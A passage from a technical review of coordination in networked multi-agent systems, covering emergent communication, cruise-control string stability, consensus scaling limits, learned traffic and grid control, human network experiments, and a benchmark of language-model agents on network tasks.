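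Dubova and colleagues attribute global agreement to long-range links. Adding such links to a ring did bring the codes together, but it also raised the agents' degree, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the links' reach. In the comparison at equal degree, a connected random graph with as few links as a ring has paths of about the same length, but some of its agents have several neighbours and others only one. The better-connected agents may be what spreads a common code.

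The dialects did not show up in the reward, which was highest on the ring, where agents had learned to vary their actions and avoid the penalty while making less use of the signals. Dialects do no harm as long as agents meet only their neighbours, but they become a problem when strangers meet. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained fully independent learners to pick up the more valuable of two items together, when each could see the value of only one. On a ring of 15 agents, pairs that were farther apart had less similar codes and were less successful together. Very small populations had a different problem. Two agents trained only with each other succeeded as a pair, but each failed with a copy of itself because it had never learned to understand its own signals.

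A network with a few well-placed links can perform nearly as well as a complete graph. Kim and Oh (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Varying Group Sizes and Connectivities*, paired 16 agents that saw only colours with 16 that saw only shapes, and let each send messages to three agents of the other kind. Success was 45 per cent when the three were the nearest agents, 58 per cent when they were random and 89 per cent in the best graph found by a search algorithm. The complete graph reached 95 per cent with more than five times as many links. In the best graph, one agent of each kind was a hub that heard from most of the others. However, these agents did not learn independently, because the listener's error signal passed back into the speaker's network during training. The search for the graph was also centralised.

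Increasing the number of agents alone seems to do little harm to signalling. When Kim and Oh enlarged fully connected groups to hundreds of agents, the messages became less alike but success held steady. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) used fully decentralised learning with up to 1,000 agents, any two of whom could meet, in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*. In each round, a speaker names one of two images with a single symbol and the listener guesses which. Each agent learns only from its own rounds. Every population trained until its agents had averaged 100,000 rounds each.

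| Agents | Successful rounds | Chance that two agents use the same symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 91.2% |
| 100 | 97.4% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 95.9% | 92.0% |

Having agents take turns speaking and listening, and having listeners learn to imitate speakers, mattered more. Ten agents still succeeded in 98 per cent of rounds when half only spoke and half only listened. But two speakers chose the same symbol less than 2 per cent of the time, and the listeners had learned each speaker's own code.

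The scoring is also far more lenient than Yamaguchi's, since each round involves one pair and is scored separately. If the whole population played at once in pairs, and a round succeeded only if every pair did, ten agents would succeed in 95 per cent of rounds and 1,000 agents in fewer than one in a billion, assuming the same success rates and independent failures.

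## Learned control of vehicles, traffic lights and power grids

Agents that share a goal and have settled on sensible rules can still fail when they control a physical system. When one driver brakes, the next driver brakes too, and each can brake a little harder than the one ahead. Engineers had studied this problem for decades before anyone trained a controller by reinforcement learning. A learned controller that reacts only to its nearest neighbours faces much the same limits as earlier designs.

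### Disturbances that grow from car to car

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen time gap behind the car in front. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, model it as

dv/dt = k₁(s − η − t_h v) + k₂(v_ahead − v)

with an added sensor delay. Here v is the car's speed, s the gap to the car ahead, η the desired gap at a standstill and t_h the time gap. The first term corrects the gap and the second matches the speeds.

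A line of cars is string stable if disturbances shrink as they pass down the line, and string unstable if some grow. Without the delay, the line is string stable when k₁t_h² + 2k₂t_h is at least 2. One of the paper's examples has k₁ = k₂ = 0.2 and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, which gives only 1.05. If the first car's speed rises and falls every 21 seconds, each follower's swings are 12 per cent wider than those of the car ahead, and the seventh follower's are more than twice as wide as the first car's. Swings that repeat more often than about every 14 seconds die out. A time gap of 2.4 seconds would make the line stable, but fewer cars would fit on the road.

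Gunter and colleagues drove seven car models from 2018 for more than 1,200 miles in total and fitted the equation to each. All seven were string unstable. In another test, seven identical cars followed a lead car that slowed by 6 miles per hour. The last car slowed by 25 miles per hour, and its cruise control then switched itself off. The disturbance grew by an average of about 23 per cent per car. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) had earlier found string instability in a 2015 electric car, in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, although some disturbances still faded in platoons of moderate size. Manufacturers designed all these controllers without learning, but a learned controller with the same gains would have the same problem.

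### Disorder and the dimension of the network

A string-stable line can still lose its shape. Bamieh, Jovanović and colleagues (2011), in *Coherence in Large-Scale Networks*, studied vehicles that each receive small random pushes and correct their course by watching neighbours within a fixed distance. The vehicles form a ring, a grid with opposite edges joined, or the equivalent in more dimensions. The measure of disorder is the variance of a vehicle's position error relative to the average error of the formation. Tegling, Mitra and colleagues (2017), in *On Fundamental Limitations of Dynamic Feedback Control in Regular Large-Scale Networks*, give its growth with the total number of vehicles, N:

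| What each vehicle measures | One dimension | Two dimensions | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and speed relative to neighbours | N³ | N | N^(1/3) |
| Relative position, and its own absolute speed | N | log N | bounded |
| Its own absolute position and speed | bounded | bounded | bounded |

If vehicles use only relative measurements, increasing their number from 20 to 200 multiplies the variance by 1,000 in one dimension, 10 in two and about 2 in three.

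The exponents follow from treating the errors as a sum of waves. As with averaging on a ring, the longest waves are the hardest to correct, because neighbours have almost the same error. If θ is 2π divided by the wavelength, the correction from relative positions and the damping from relative speeds are both proportional to θ², and the variance of the wave is proportional to 1/θ⁴. In d dimensions the longest wave spans N^(1/d) vehicles, so its variance grows like N^(4/d). Dividing by N gives its contribution per vehicle, N^(4/d − 1), so the exponents are 3, 1 and 1/3 in one, two and three dimensions.

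If each vehicle has a speedometer, the damping does not vanish for long waves. The variance of a wave with wavenumber θ is then proportional to 1/θ², and the longest wave contributes N^(2/d − 1) per vehicle, which is N in one dimension. In two dimensions the exponent is zero, but waves of all lengths contribute about equally and their sum grows like log N. In three dimensions the longest wave contributes less as N grows, and the total stays bounded.

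Bamieh and colleagues simulated 100 vehicles and found that the gaps between neighbours stayed fairly even while the whole platoon slowly stretched and shrank. They regard this motion as a threat to traffic flow more than to safety. However, when vehicles in a line use only relative measurements, the variance of the gap between neighbours also grows, in proportion to the number of vehicles.

Bamieh and colleagues proved that better tuning cannot change these powers of N for identical, symmetric linear controllers with a fixed range, limited control effort and no memory. A neural network is not linear, so the proof doesn't strictly cover learned control. But a smooth network without memory responds almost linearly to small disturbances, so the same limit probably applies to it in steady driving.

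Giving controllers memory is more promising. Tegling and colleagues proved that letting each controller remember one quantity does not improve the scaling if all measurements are relative, and they conjecture that no finite number of remembered quantities would. If each controller also has a speedometer, one remembered quantity is enough to keep the variance bounded, even in one dimension. The controller adds up its speed readings to estimate how far it has strayed, and neighbours average these estimates so that small measurement errors don't make them drift apart. Engineers have proposed similar controllers for regulating the frequency of power networks. The controllers must communicate their estimates because their neighbours' sensors cannot measure them. Noise and bias in the readings can reduce the benefit.

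### Stable with 34 agents, unstable with 35

Growth in a network can also make it unstable outright. Tegling, Bamieh and Sandberg (2022), in *Scale Fragilities in Localized Consensus Dynamics*, studied agents that should reach agreement while new ones join under the same rule. In one example, each agent controls the rate at which its acceleration changes:

x‴_i = −Σ_j [0.5(x_i − x_j) + (x′_i − x′_j) + (x″_i − x″_j)]

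The sum is over its neighbours, and the primes denote rates of change. The agents reach agreement only if the graph's algebraic connectivity is above 0.5. Algebraic connectivity, which is high for a well-connected graph, is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, a matrix with the agents' degrees on the diagonal and −1 for every link. In a simulation on a flat network of triangles, 34 agents had a connectivity of 0.536 and settled. Adding a 35th agent with four links lowered the connectivity to 0.493, and the agents' positions began to swing more and more widely.

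On a ring, the same rule works for eight agents but fails for nine. On a complete graph, it works for any number because the connectivity equals the number of agents. Adding a link between existing agents never lowers the connectivity, so denser graphs are safer here, even though they made Q-learning harder to stabilise. In the Q-learning theorems, each extra link adds payoffs that a neighbour's learning can disturb. The agents here, by contrast, affect each other only through what they measure, and each link pulls two of them towards agreement.

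A sparse network can still be safe if it is an expander, the kind of graph that also makes averaging fast, but only if it has no leader. If one agent holds a fixed position for the others to follow, the relevant eigenvalue is at most that leader's number of neighbours divided by N − 1. Under the rule above, if the leader has four neighbours, nine agents are too many, whatever the shape of the rest of the graph. Tegling, Middleton and Seron (2019), in *Scalability and Fragility in Bounded-Degree Consensus Networks*, found that introducing a leader can worsen performance by orders of magnitude even when the network stays stable.

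Larger neighbourhoods can restore stability. On a ring of N agents without a leader, neighbourhoods that grow in proportion to N^(2/3) are enough, so eight times as many agents need neighbourhoods four times as large. With a leader, neighbourhoods have to grow in proportion to N.

Ordinary cars control their acceleration rather than its rate of change, and they can become unstable on a closed loop if each driver responds only to the car ahead. If a car's acceleration is 0.1 times its position error plus 1 times the speed difference, the stability condition of Tegling and colleagues allows at most 14 cars on the loop. In an open line, any number of these cars would be stable, although disturbances may still grow from car to car.

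All these results assume that nobody retunes the controllers as the network grows. This assumption matters for learned control because designers may want to train a policy on a small system and copy it to a large one, and a policy that performs well with 34 agents may not perform well with 35.

### Messages between neighbouring learners

Chu, Chinchali and Katti (2020), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control*, compared several ways of sharing information on four simulated tasks. In two of them, agents control traffic lights, on a five-by-five grid and on a network of 28 junctions from Monaco. In the other two, eight cars in a line must either close a large gap at the front or slow down together. Every tenth of a second, each car chooses among four settings of a standard car-following rule. The road layout and the line of cars determine which agents affect which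 others, and the researchers did not vary these graphs.

The learners pursue a common goal to a degree that depends on a spatial discount, α. Agent i tries to maximise

Σ_t γ^t Σ_j α^(d_ij) r_j,t

where d_ij is the number of links between agents i and j, and r_j,t is agent j's reward at step t. With α = 0 each agent counts only its own reward, and with α = 1 it counts everyone's equally. Even at α = 0.9, the light at the centre of the grid gives its own queue only about 5 per cent of the total weight. So these learners have little incentive to defect, and the comparison tests how well they coordinate.

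In the paper's own method, NeurComm, each agent sends its neighbours its observation, its latest action probabilities and the hidden state of its neural network at every step. The hidden state is a list of numbers that summarises what the agent has observed and received so far, so it also carries information from more distant agents, one link per step. On the traffic grid, where a step lasts five seconds, a light can receive information from the opposite corner after 35 seconds. During training, error signals also pass back along the links, so each agent learns to send messages that help the others.

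The researchers trained each method for a million steps, froze the policies and tested them in 50 new episodes. The table gives average costs, so lower is better.

| What the agents share | Traffic grid | Monaco | Cars closing a gap | Cars slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 160 | 370 | 262 | 2,209 |
| Action probabilities | 156 | 359 | 58 | 698 |
| Averaged critics | 188 | 529 | 420 | 1,038 |
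| Messages, averaged on arrival (CommNet) | 165 | 263 | 96 | 951 |
| Messages, summed on arrival (DIAL) | 214 | 339 | 246 | 1,112 |
| Messages, kept separate (NeurComm) | 136 | 226 | 95 | 935 |

NeurComm cut the cost by 15 per cent on the grid and 39 per cent in Monaco, compared with sending no messages. However, two of the three message-passing methods did worse than no messages on the grid, so how agents combine messages matters as much as the links between them. Averaging the critics performed worst in Monaco. This fits Varela and colleagues' finding that identical critics give different estimates when each receives only local observations.

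The cars did best when they shared only action probabilities. Chu and colleagues suggest that delayed information may help little in tasks that are simple but need fast reactions. The averages for the cars are also less reliable, because every agent loses 1,000 points after a single collision. None of the methods solved the older problem of disturbances along a line of cars. The first car reached its target speed and gap, but the controllers had difficulty removing the disturbance further back.

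The best spatial discount, α, depended on whether the agents exchanged messages. NeurComm did best with α = 1 on every task. Learners without messages did best with 0.9 on both road networks and 0.8 when the cars had to slow down. An agent that cannot see distant events cannot easily tell how it contributed to distant rewards, so those rewards act mostly as noise. Communication therefore makes it practical for agents to pursue the whole network's goal.

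Although better coordination served the stated goal, it did not always help drivers. In Monaco, the communicating lights learned to block short roads at the edge of the network. This kept cars out of the network and added only a small queue, but delays at the junctions rose quickly.

With "no messages", these critics still receive the neighbours' actions, so learning is not fully independent. The paper has no centrally controlled baseline, so it cannot show how much performance the agents lost by acting on local information.

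*TAPE* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) varies the graph that determines whose rewards an agent counts. Each agent maximises its own contribution to the team's reward plus the contributions of the agents it is linked to. The method is meant to address a problem with shared objectives, where one agent's mistake can make another's good action look bad, as in the penalty game. Counting fewer agents reduces this problem but also weakens the incentive to cooperate.

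Lou and colleagues linked agents using Erdős–Rényi, small-world and preferential-attachment graphs. Erdős–Rényi graphs worked best, which the researchers attribute to the greater variety of groups these graphs produce. The benchmarks were games, including simulated battles, in which no roads or wires limit which agents affect each other. It is therefore unclear whether random links would beat a spatial discount in traffic, where influence fades with distance.

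### Hundreds and thousands of traffic lights

More recent work has moved to larger road networks. In *CoordLight*, Zhang and colleagues train one learner per junction on three traffic datasets with up to 196 junctions. The road map again fixes the graph that determines which agents are neighbours. Each agent observes how many vehicles are stopping, arriving and leaving on each lane, and where the moving ones are. An attention mechanism weights each neighbour according to current traffic, so the junction that most affects the agent can count most. The agent's critic also receives the neighbours' states and actions during training. The method achieved shorter average travel times than the other learning methods on all three datasets. Tests with individual parts removed suggest that the richer observations and the attention to neighbours both helped.

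The largest well-known test is an older one, *Toward a Thousand Lights* (2020), in which Chen, Wei and colleagues simulated 2,510 traffic lights in Manhattan. The lights send no messages but share one neural network, and each is trained to reduce the "pressure" at its junction, which is the difference between the traffic on its incoming and outgoing roads. A light gains nothing by this measure when it releases cars into a full road, so it has no incentive to clear its own queue at a neighbour's expense. The reward therefore provides some of the coordination that other methods get from communication.

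Manhattan has about a hundred times as many traffic lights as the five-by-five grid, but each light still directly affects only a few neighbours. The test shows that learning is feasible at this size, but the streets and traffic also differ from the grid's, so the effect of size alone on cooperation remains unclear.

*Large-scale Regional Traffic Signal Control Based on Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes one learner for a whole region rather than many, on the grounds that a single control centre usually runs the region's signals and can observe all its roads. If the data already arrive in one place, the remaining reasons to decentralise are the number of joint actions that a single learner must choose among, delays, and the consequences of the centre failing.

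### Graph neural networks and reach

Many recent controllers process information from neighbours with a graph neural network. Each agent starts with a list of numbers, x_i, such as its observation. In every layer of the network, it combines its own list with those of its neighbours:

x_i′ = W₁x_i + Σ_j a_ij W₂x_j

*GRA* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. Training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂. An attention mechanism sets the weights a_ij by comparing the agent's list with each neighbour's, and makes the weights add up to 1. The overall procedure is called message passing because each layer amounts to one round of messages.

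Each layer brings in information from one link further away, so the number of layers, or depth, sets the distance from which an agent receives information, as the radius κ does in the theorems on exponential decay. Adding layers brings in more distant causes but makes learning harder. It also tends to make all agents' lists alike, because each layer mixes neighbours' lists.

Depth also adds delay if agents need the graph network to choose their actions, since a controller with three layers has to wait for three rounds of messages at every step. NeurComm avoids this wait by spreading the rounds over successive steps, so the information it receives from distant agents is old. Tang and colleagues use the graph network only in the critic, during training, so each agent can act on its own observation without waiting for messages.

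The graph links two agents if one's policy can change the other's reward. One layer gathers the rewards of linked agents, and three layers gather observations. A decentralised version uses one layer for both, so each agent needs data only from its immediate neighbours. This version outperformed two standard methods, MADDPG and MAPPO, whose critics receive all agents' observations during training. This suggests that leaving out irrelevant agents can be more useful than seeing the whole system. But the methods also differ in how their critics use rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using data from fewer agents.

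*Q-MARL* (Vo and Lin, 2025) lets the graph change as agents move. Each agent is at the centre of its own small sub-graph and also belongs to its neighbours' sub-graphs. Before acting, it combines the recommendations from all of them. If each sub-graph includes only the central agent's immediate neighbours (a depth of one), an agent with four neighbours combines five recommendations. Vo and Lin report that the method handles thousands of agents in cooperative and competitive simulations, and that other approaches struggle with 50.

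Large numbers of agents are manageable because they can all use the same matrices, whose size does not depend on the number of agents. The trained network can even run on a larger graph without changes. But this kind of growth made the 35-agent network unstable, so a designer would have to test the trained network again at the new size.

### Voltage control

In a power grid, a generator or solar inverter that adjusts its output changes the voltage along the lines connected to it, so a controller that corrects its own voltage can push a neighbour's out of range. The electrical lines form the interaction graph, which can differ from the communication graph.

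*PowerNet* (2021) trained small generators to keep voltages near their target in two simulated microgrids, one with 6 generators and one with 20. It used the spatial discount and had neighbouring generators learn what messages to send each other. The method outperformed a conventional controller and several other multi-agent learners. As in the traffic studies, the paper took its test networks as given, so the two microgrids differ in wiring as well as in number of generators.

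### From simulation to the road

Controllers for real infrastructure rarely keep learning after deployment because of concerns about safety and efficiency, according to Chu and colleagues. Engineers instead train a policy offline, test it extensively, and then monitor its performance to decide when to retrain it.

The best-known field test followed this pattern. In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium of universities, car makers and public agencies put 100 specially equipped cars into traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville to smooth stop-and-go waves on an ordinary highway and so save fuel for everyone. The test built on a ring-track experiment, which Gunter and colleagues cite, in which a single automated car eliminated the stop-and-go waves of the human drivers around it.

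Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe the control system in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*. A central planner collected traffic data and sent target speeds to the cars over the mobile network. In each car, a local controller used the car's sensors and adjusted or overrode its cruise control. Some of these controllers were designed conventionally. The researchers trained the others by reinforcement learning in simulation, using recorded drives from the same highway, and did not update them on the road.

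The researchers used roadside cameras to record the movements of passing vehicles and estimated fuel use from those movements. Human-driven cars tended to use less fuel the closer they followed a controlled car. This is encouraging, but the researchers compared cars within the same traffic rather than comparing the same rush hour with and without controlled cars. Drivers close behind a controlled car may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

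The test involved many learned controllers but little multi-agent learning. Each controller was a copy of a policy trained as a single agent, and most of the drivers around it were human. The policies were also fixed, which removed the non-stationarity caused by agents learning at the same time. The test therefore does not show whether 100 cars that kept adapting to each other would have settled into stable behaviour. Fixing the policies does not prevent string instability, which all seven of the commercial systems had even though none of them learned.

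## Laboratory experiments with people on networks

Most drivers in the Nashville test were human, and people are also learners who adjust to their neighbours. In a laboratory, researchers can connect people by any graph and place each person on it at random, so a difference in behaviour between two graphs is due to the graphs or to chance. Field data rarely allow this inference, because researchers can't change the network. In most of these experiments, players see exactly the people who affect their payoffs, so the interaction graph is also the communication graph.

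### Dilemmas on fixed networks

In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) had 1,229 Spanish school students play the game at the same time. They put 625 on a 25-by-25 grid with opposite edges joined, where everyone had 4 neighbours, and 604 on a network with hubs, where people had between 2 and 16 neighbours. In every round, each student chose one action for all neighbours. On each link, both players earned 7 units if both cooperated, a lone defector earned 10, and all other payoffs were zero.

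Over 51 rounds, cooperation fell quickly from about 60 per cent to 40 and then slowly to about 30, almost identically on the two networks. The hubs that promote cooperation among copying agents made no visible difference. However, the screen showed each neighbour's payoff adjusted for the number of links, so players couldn't see that a hub earned more in total, as the copying agents could.

The students didn't respond to the payoffs they could see either. Those who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many neighbours had cooperated too. Those who had just defected responded weakly to their neighbours, and if anything exploited the cooperative ones. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had used a model based on the same behaviour in earlier experiments to predict that the network would not affect cooperation.

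Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, reached a similar conclusion with groups of 24 people recruited online. In each of 10 rounds, players received 10 points each and could contribute some of them. The computer increased each contribution and split it equally among the player and five neighbours, so contributing helped the group but left the contributor with fewer points. The experiments used five graphs, ranging from four separate groups of six to a random graph in which few of a player's neighbours were linked to each other.

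Contributions declined similarly on all five graphs. Because everyone had five neighbours, this experiment isolates the effects of clustering and path length better than most of the simulations with learners, although three to eight games per graph could easily be too few to detect a modest effect. Suri and Watts also criticised an earlier experiment by Cassar that had found differences between graphs. Those differences appeared early in the games and hardly grew afterwards, so they probably reflected chance differences in how generous the players were at the start.

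To find out why the graph made no difference, Suri and Watts replaced four players with programs that always contributed everything or always contributed nothing. People contributed more when they were next to a generous program and less when they were next to a selfish one. Clustering made neighbours behave more alike, but it reinforced low contributions as readily as high ones. But people two links away from a generous program contributed no more than people in the same positions in all-human games.

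### When a fixed network does help

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) tested the rule that cooperation spreads among copying agents if the benefit–cost ratio exceeds the degree. They placed people on rings with 2, 4 or 6 neighbours each. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 20, 40 or 60 points, so the ratio was 2, 4 or 6 and exceeded the degree in three of the nine combinations.

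Four online groups, averaging about 24 people, played each combination for 15 rounds. In the second half of the game, cooperation levelled off in the three combinations above the threshold and kept falling in the other six. When the researchers reshuffled positions every round, cooperation fell even in the combinations above the threshold. A 50-round test with 109 people at Yale, each with two neighbours and a ratio of 6, showed the same contrast between fixed and reshuffled positions.

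When the ratio is high, players give up little to help their neighbours. This alone might have explained the result, but the difference remained after Rand and colleagues controlled for the ratio. For 24 players, the exact version of the rule raises the thresholds for 2, 4 and 6 neighbours to 2.2, 5.5 and 11, but it sorts the nine combinations in the same way.

Suri and Watts's result is compatible with the rule. Rand and colleagues put the effective ratio in that game at 2.67, far below the five neighbours each player had, so contributions should have declined on every graph. The players also couldn't see their neighbours' payoffs, so they couldn't have copied whoever earned most.

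The Spanish grid is a real conflict. Its payoffs don't separate into a benefit and a cost, so the ratio takes a more general form:

(T + R − P − S) / (T + P − R − S)

Here T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector. With T = 10, R = 7 and P = S = 0, the ratio is 17/3, or 5.67. That is above the degree of 4, yet cooperation fell to about 30 per cent.

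Rand and colleagues object that there was only one run per network. But if influence reaches only direct neighbours, distant parts of a grid of 625 people are almost separate groups, so one run gives more evidence than it seems to. They also suggest, plausibly, that teenagers experiment more and that random switching breaks up groups of cooperators. In their own groups above the threshold, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated still defected 5.1 per cent of the time, which by their calculation raises the threshold for four neighbours from 4 to 4.99. Somewhat more switching could raise it past 5.67, but they did not measure how often the Spanish students switched.

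The length of the games may matter too. Rand and colleagues judged whether cooperation was stable with four neighbours from the last seven rounds of a short game. After its initial drop, cooperation on the Spanish grid fell by roughly 10 percentage points in about forty rounds, or less than two points every seven rounds. Four groups of 24 people could not reveal such a slow decline. The 50-round test covered only a ring where each person had two neighbours, so the evidence for lasting cooperation is good there but much weaker with four neighbours.

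It is also unclear why people would follow a rule derived for agents that copy. Rand and colleagues note that when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds the number of neighbours, a single cooperating neighbour repays the full cost of cooperating, so people content to break even would keep cooperating. The Spanish result also counts against this explanation, because cooperators in that experiment could never earn less than zero, which was the payoff for mutual defection.

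People cooperate more when they can choose their neighbours. In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011), cooperation stayed high when players could change their links often, but not when they could do so only rarely. In mild dilemmas, Weng and Lee's rewiring Q-learners also did best when they could rewire at every step.

### Consensus and colouring

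When players share a goal, the effect of a link depends on whether they need to act alike or differently. Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik (2010), in *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus*, gave 36 students both kinds of task on the same 18 networks. In the consensus task, everyone had to choose the same colour from a set of nine. In the colouring task, everyone had to choose a different colour from all their neighbours. Each player saw only their neighbours' colours and earned two dollars if the whole network succeeded within three minutes.

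The networks started as a chain of six groups of six players. Each player had links to everyone else in the group, and a single link joined each group to the next. The researchers then rewired links at random with a probability between 0 and 1, keeping the number of links fixed. Players solved 35 of the 36 games. Rewiring made consensus faster and colouring slower.

When the task was to agree on one colour, each group on the original chain quickly settled on a colour and then kept it even when neighbouring groups had chosen another. Rewiring let more people see the rival colour. In the colouring task, a close-knit group could settle its colours with little outside interference, but after rewiring a change could create conflicts far away. Rewiring also had opposite effects on the two tasks when simulated players simply chose the colour with the fewest conflicts, so the difference doesn't depend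 on anything peculiar to people.

The number of colours may explain part of the reversal. In the colouring task, players received only the minimum number of colours that their network required. A group of six needs six colours, while a random graph with this many links typically needs three or four. Rewiring therefore probably left players with fewer colours to choose from as well as more distant neighbours.

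An earlier experiment, *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks* (2006), seems to show the opposite effect on colouring. Kearns, Suri and Montfort gave groups of 38 students five minutes to colour six networks, again with as few colours as possible. The table compares their times with the number of colour changes a simple computer program needed.

| Network | Colours | Average path length | Average time | Games solved | Program's colour changes |
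|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 9.8 | 144 s | 5 of 6 | 378 |
| Ring with 5 extra links | 2 | 5.6 | 121 s | 7 of 7 | 687 |
| Ring with 20 extra links | 2 | 3.3 | 66 s | 6 of 6 | 8,265 |
| Ring with two hubs | 2 | 2.3 | 41 s | 7 of 7 | 8,797 |
| Preferential attachment, 2 links per new player | 3 | 2.6 | 220 s | 2 of 6 | 1,744 |
| Preferential attachment, 3 links per new player | 4 | 2.1 | 155 s | 4 of 6 | 4,703 |

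Long-range links made colouring faster on the rings. With two colours, this task is equivalent to reaching consensus. Only two solutions exist, and everyone has to settle on the same one. If every second player on the ring swapped the names of the colours, a correct colouring would become unanimous agreement. The extra links preserve this equivalence, so they help for the same reason that they help consensus.

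They hindered the program because it picked a colour at random whenever its neighbours already used every colour, which happens very often with two colours and many neighbours. People could instead choose the colour that caused fewer conflicts, and some reported doing so. The difficulty of a graph can therefore depend on the rule used to choose colours.

Kearns and colleagues also varied what players saw without changing who affected them. Players coloured the ring-based networks much faster when everyone could see the whole network. On the preferential-attachment networks, players with the full view failed in all four games, while those with a local view solved six of eight. The full view may have distracted players from their own conflicts. Mohan and Biro (2026) found in *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads* that more information can also slow down two people who have to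 develop a shared ranking of colours.

### Agreeing on a name

In the consensus task, players earned money only if everyone agreed. In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (Centola and Baronchelli, 2015), players were paid for agreeing in pairs. In each round, two people saw the same photograph of a face and each typed a name for it. They won a small amount if the names matched and lost a small amount if they didn't, and the game lasted up to 40 rounds (Penn Today, *Penn profs name game shows how social norms arise*, 2015). Nobody knew how many others were playing.

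Groups of 24 people played on a ring-like lattice or a random graph, where each player had four neighbours, or met partners drawn from the whole group. On the lattice, some groups matched names half the time as early as round 4, but after 25 rounds no group on either fixed graph matched more than 75 per cent of the time. The most popular name reached only a third of the players on average. Groups that drew partners from everyone started more slowly, but all agreed on a single name by round 22.

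People with fixed partners could succeed with a name shared only locally, and then had little reason to give it up. Keeping the same partners therefore prevented general agreement in the naming experiment, although it helped cooperation in Rand and colleagues' dilemma. Reshuffling partners had the opposite effect in each case. The random graph's shorter paths did not help people reach general agreement in the time available.

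Centola and Baronchelli then doubled the group size to 48 players. Rival names still survived on the fixed graphs, and groups with changing partners still agreed on a single name. This is one of the few human experiments to vary the number of players while keeping their degree fixed, though only over a small range.

### A little randomness at the centre

Players can also get stuck in a colouring task when no single change would reduce the number of conflicts, so someone has to make things temporarily worse. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, tested whether bots could do this for a group. They recruited 4,000 people online for 230 three-colour games on preferential-attachment networks of 20 players. In most games, bots replaced three of the people.

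Every 1.5 seconds, each bot picked a colour at random with a probability of 0, 10 or 30 per cent, and otherwise chose the colour with the fewest conflicts. The researchers placed the bots at the best-connected positions, the least connected ones or random ones. The bots clearly helped only when they had 10 per cent randomness and were at the best-connected positions. Groups with these bots solved 85 per cent of games within five minutes, compared with 67 per cent for people alone, and the median time fell from 232 to 103 seconds.

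Central bots without randomness reduced the number of conflicts but prolonged the ones that no single player could resolve. Bots with 30 per cent randomness had the opposite effects. Bots with 10 per cent randomness each made a random choice about once every 15 seconds, which left their neighbours time to respond. They also changed how people played with each other, making central players more random and peripheral players less random.

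Because nine kinds of bot were tested, one might appear to help by luck. The successful kind had a p-value of 0.015, and if all nine kinds were useless, independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low about 13 per cent of the time. But luck is a less likely explanation given that a further 340 people, who knew they were playing with bots, solved a matched set of 20 networks about as fast.

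### What carries over to artificial learners

The coordination results from people apply best to artificial agents where simple rules reproduce them, as they do for the reversal that Judd and colleagues found. *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (Jones, Pauls and Fu, 2021) reports that randomness also helps artificial agents solve colouring tasks. This suggests that designers could give agents different exploration rates depending on their positions in the network, although Q-learners that keep updating may respond differently from people to a hub that acts partly at random.

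The dilemma results transfer less well to artificial learners because people arrive with norms. About 60 per cent of the Spanish students cooperated before they had any experience of the game. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) reproduces their play with a model that weighs personal gain against conformity. An artificial learner has no such norms unless a designer builds them in or the learner acquires them.

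People also read the payoff table in advance and play only 10 to 60 rounds, whereas Son and colleagues' Q-learners played 100,000. A human group that seems permanently divided may just need more time. Dubova and colleagues' learners reached almost complete agreement on random graphs, but they had 120,000 rounds to do it.

Most of the human groups had fewer than 50 members. The Spanish experiment was much larger, but it compared two graphs of similar size, so it cannot show whether cooperation among people changes as a network grows from dozens of members to hundreds.

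## Experiments with networks of language-model agents

Unlike the learners in earlier sections, most agents built on large language models don't update their weights while they work. Their behaviour changes only as their context, the text they have read and written so far, grows. Experiments with these agents therefore test how well a fixed policy coordinates over a graph more than whether learning converges. The agents can also send richer messages than the numbers that networked Q-learners exchange, such as a proposed plan, an objection to one or a third agent's report.

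### Five tasks with local messages

*AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from five problems that computer scientists use to study networks of processors. All agents in a network are copies of the same model. Each agent is given its own name, its neighbours' names and the number of agents, and it can send messages only to its neighbours. All agents send their messages at the same time and read their neighbours' messages in the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, each agent gives a final answer, and the network succeeds only if the answers together form a fully correct solution. The table gives the share of networks that succeeded for two of the ten models tested.

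| Task | The network succeeds if | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring | no two neighbours choose the same group | 62% | 5% |
| Matching | agents form pairs and leave no two neighbours both unpaired | 75% | 12% |
| Vertex cover | every link has a coordinator at one end and no coordinator is superfluous | 73% | 22% |
| Leader election | exactly one agent says it is the leader | 89% | 86% |
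| Consensus | all agents choose the same number, 0 or 1 | 99% | 99% |

In colouring, matching and vertex cover, an agent's answer can conflict only with its neighbours' answers, so the communication graph is also the interaction graph. In leader election and consensus, any one agent's answer can make the whole group fail, so the interaction graph is complete even when the communication graph is sparse.

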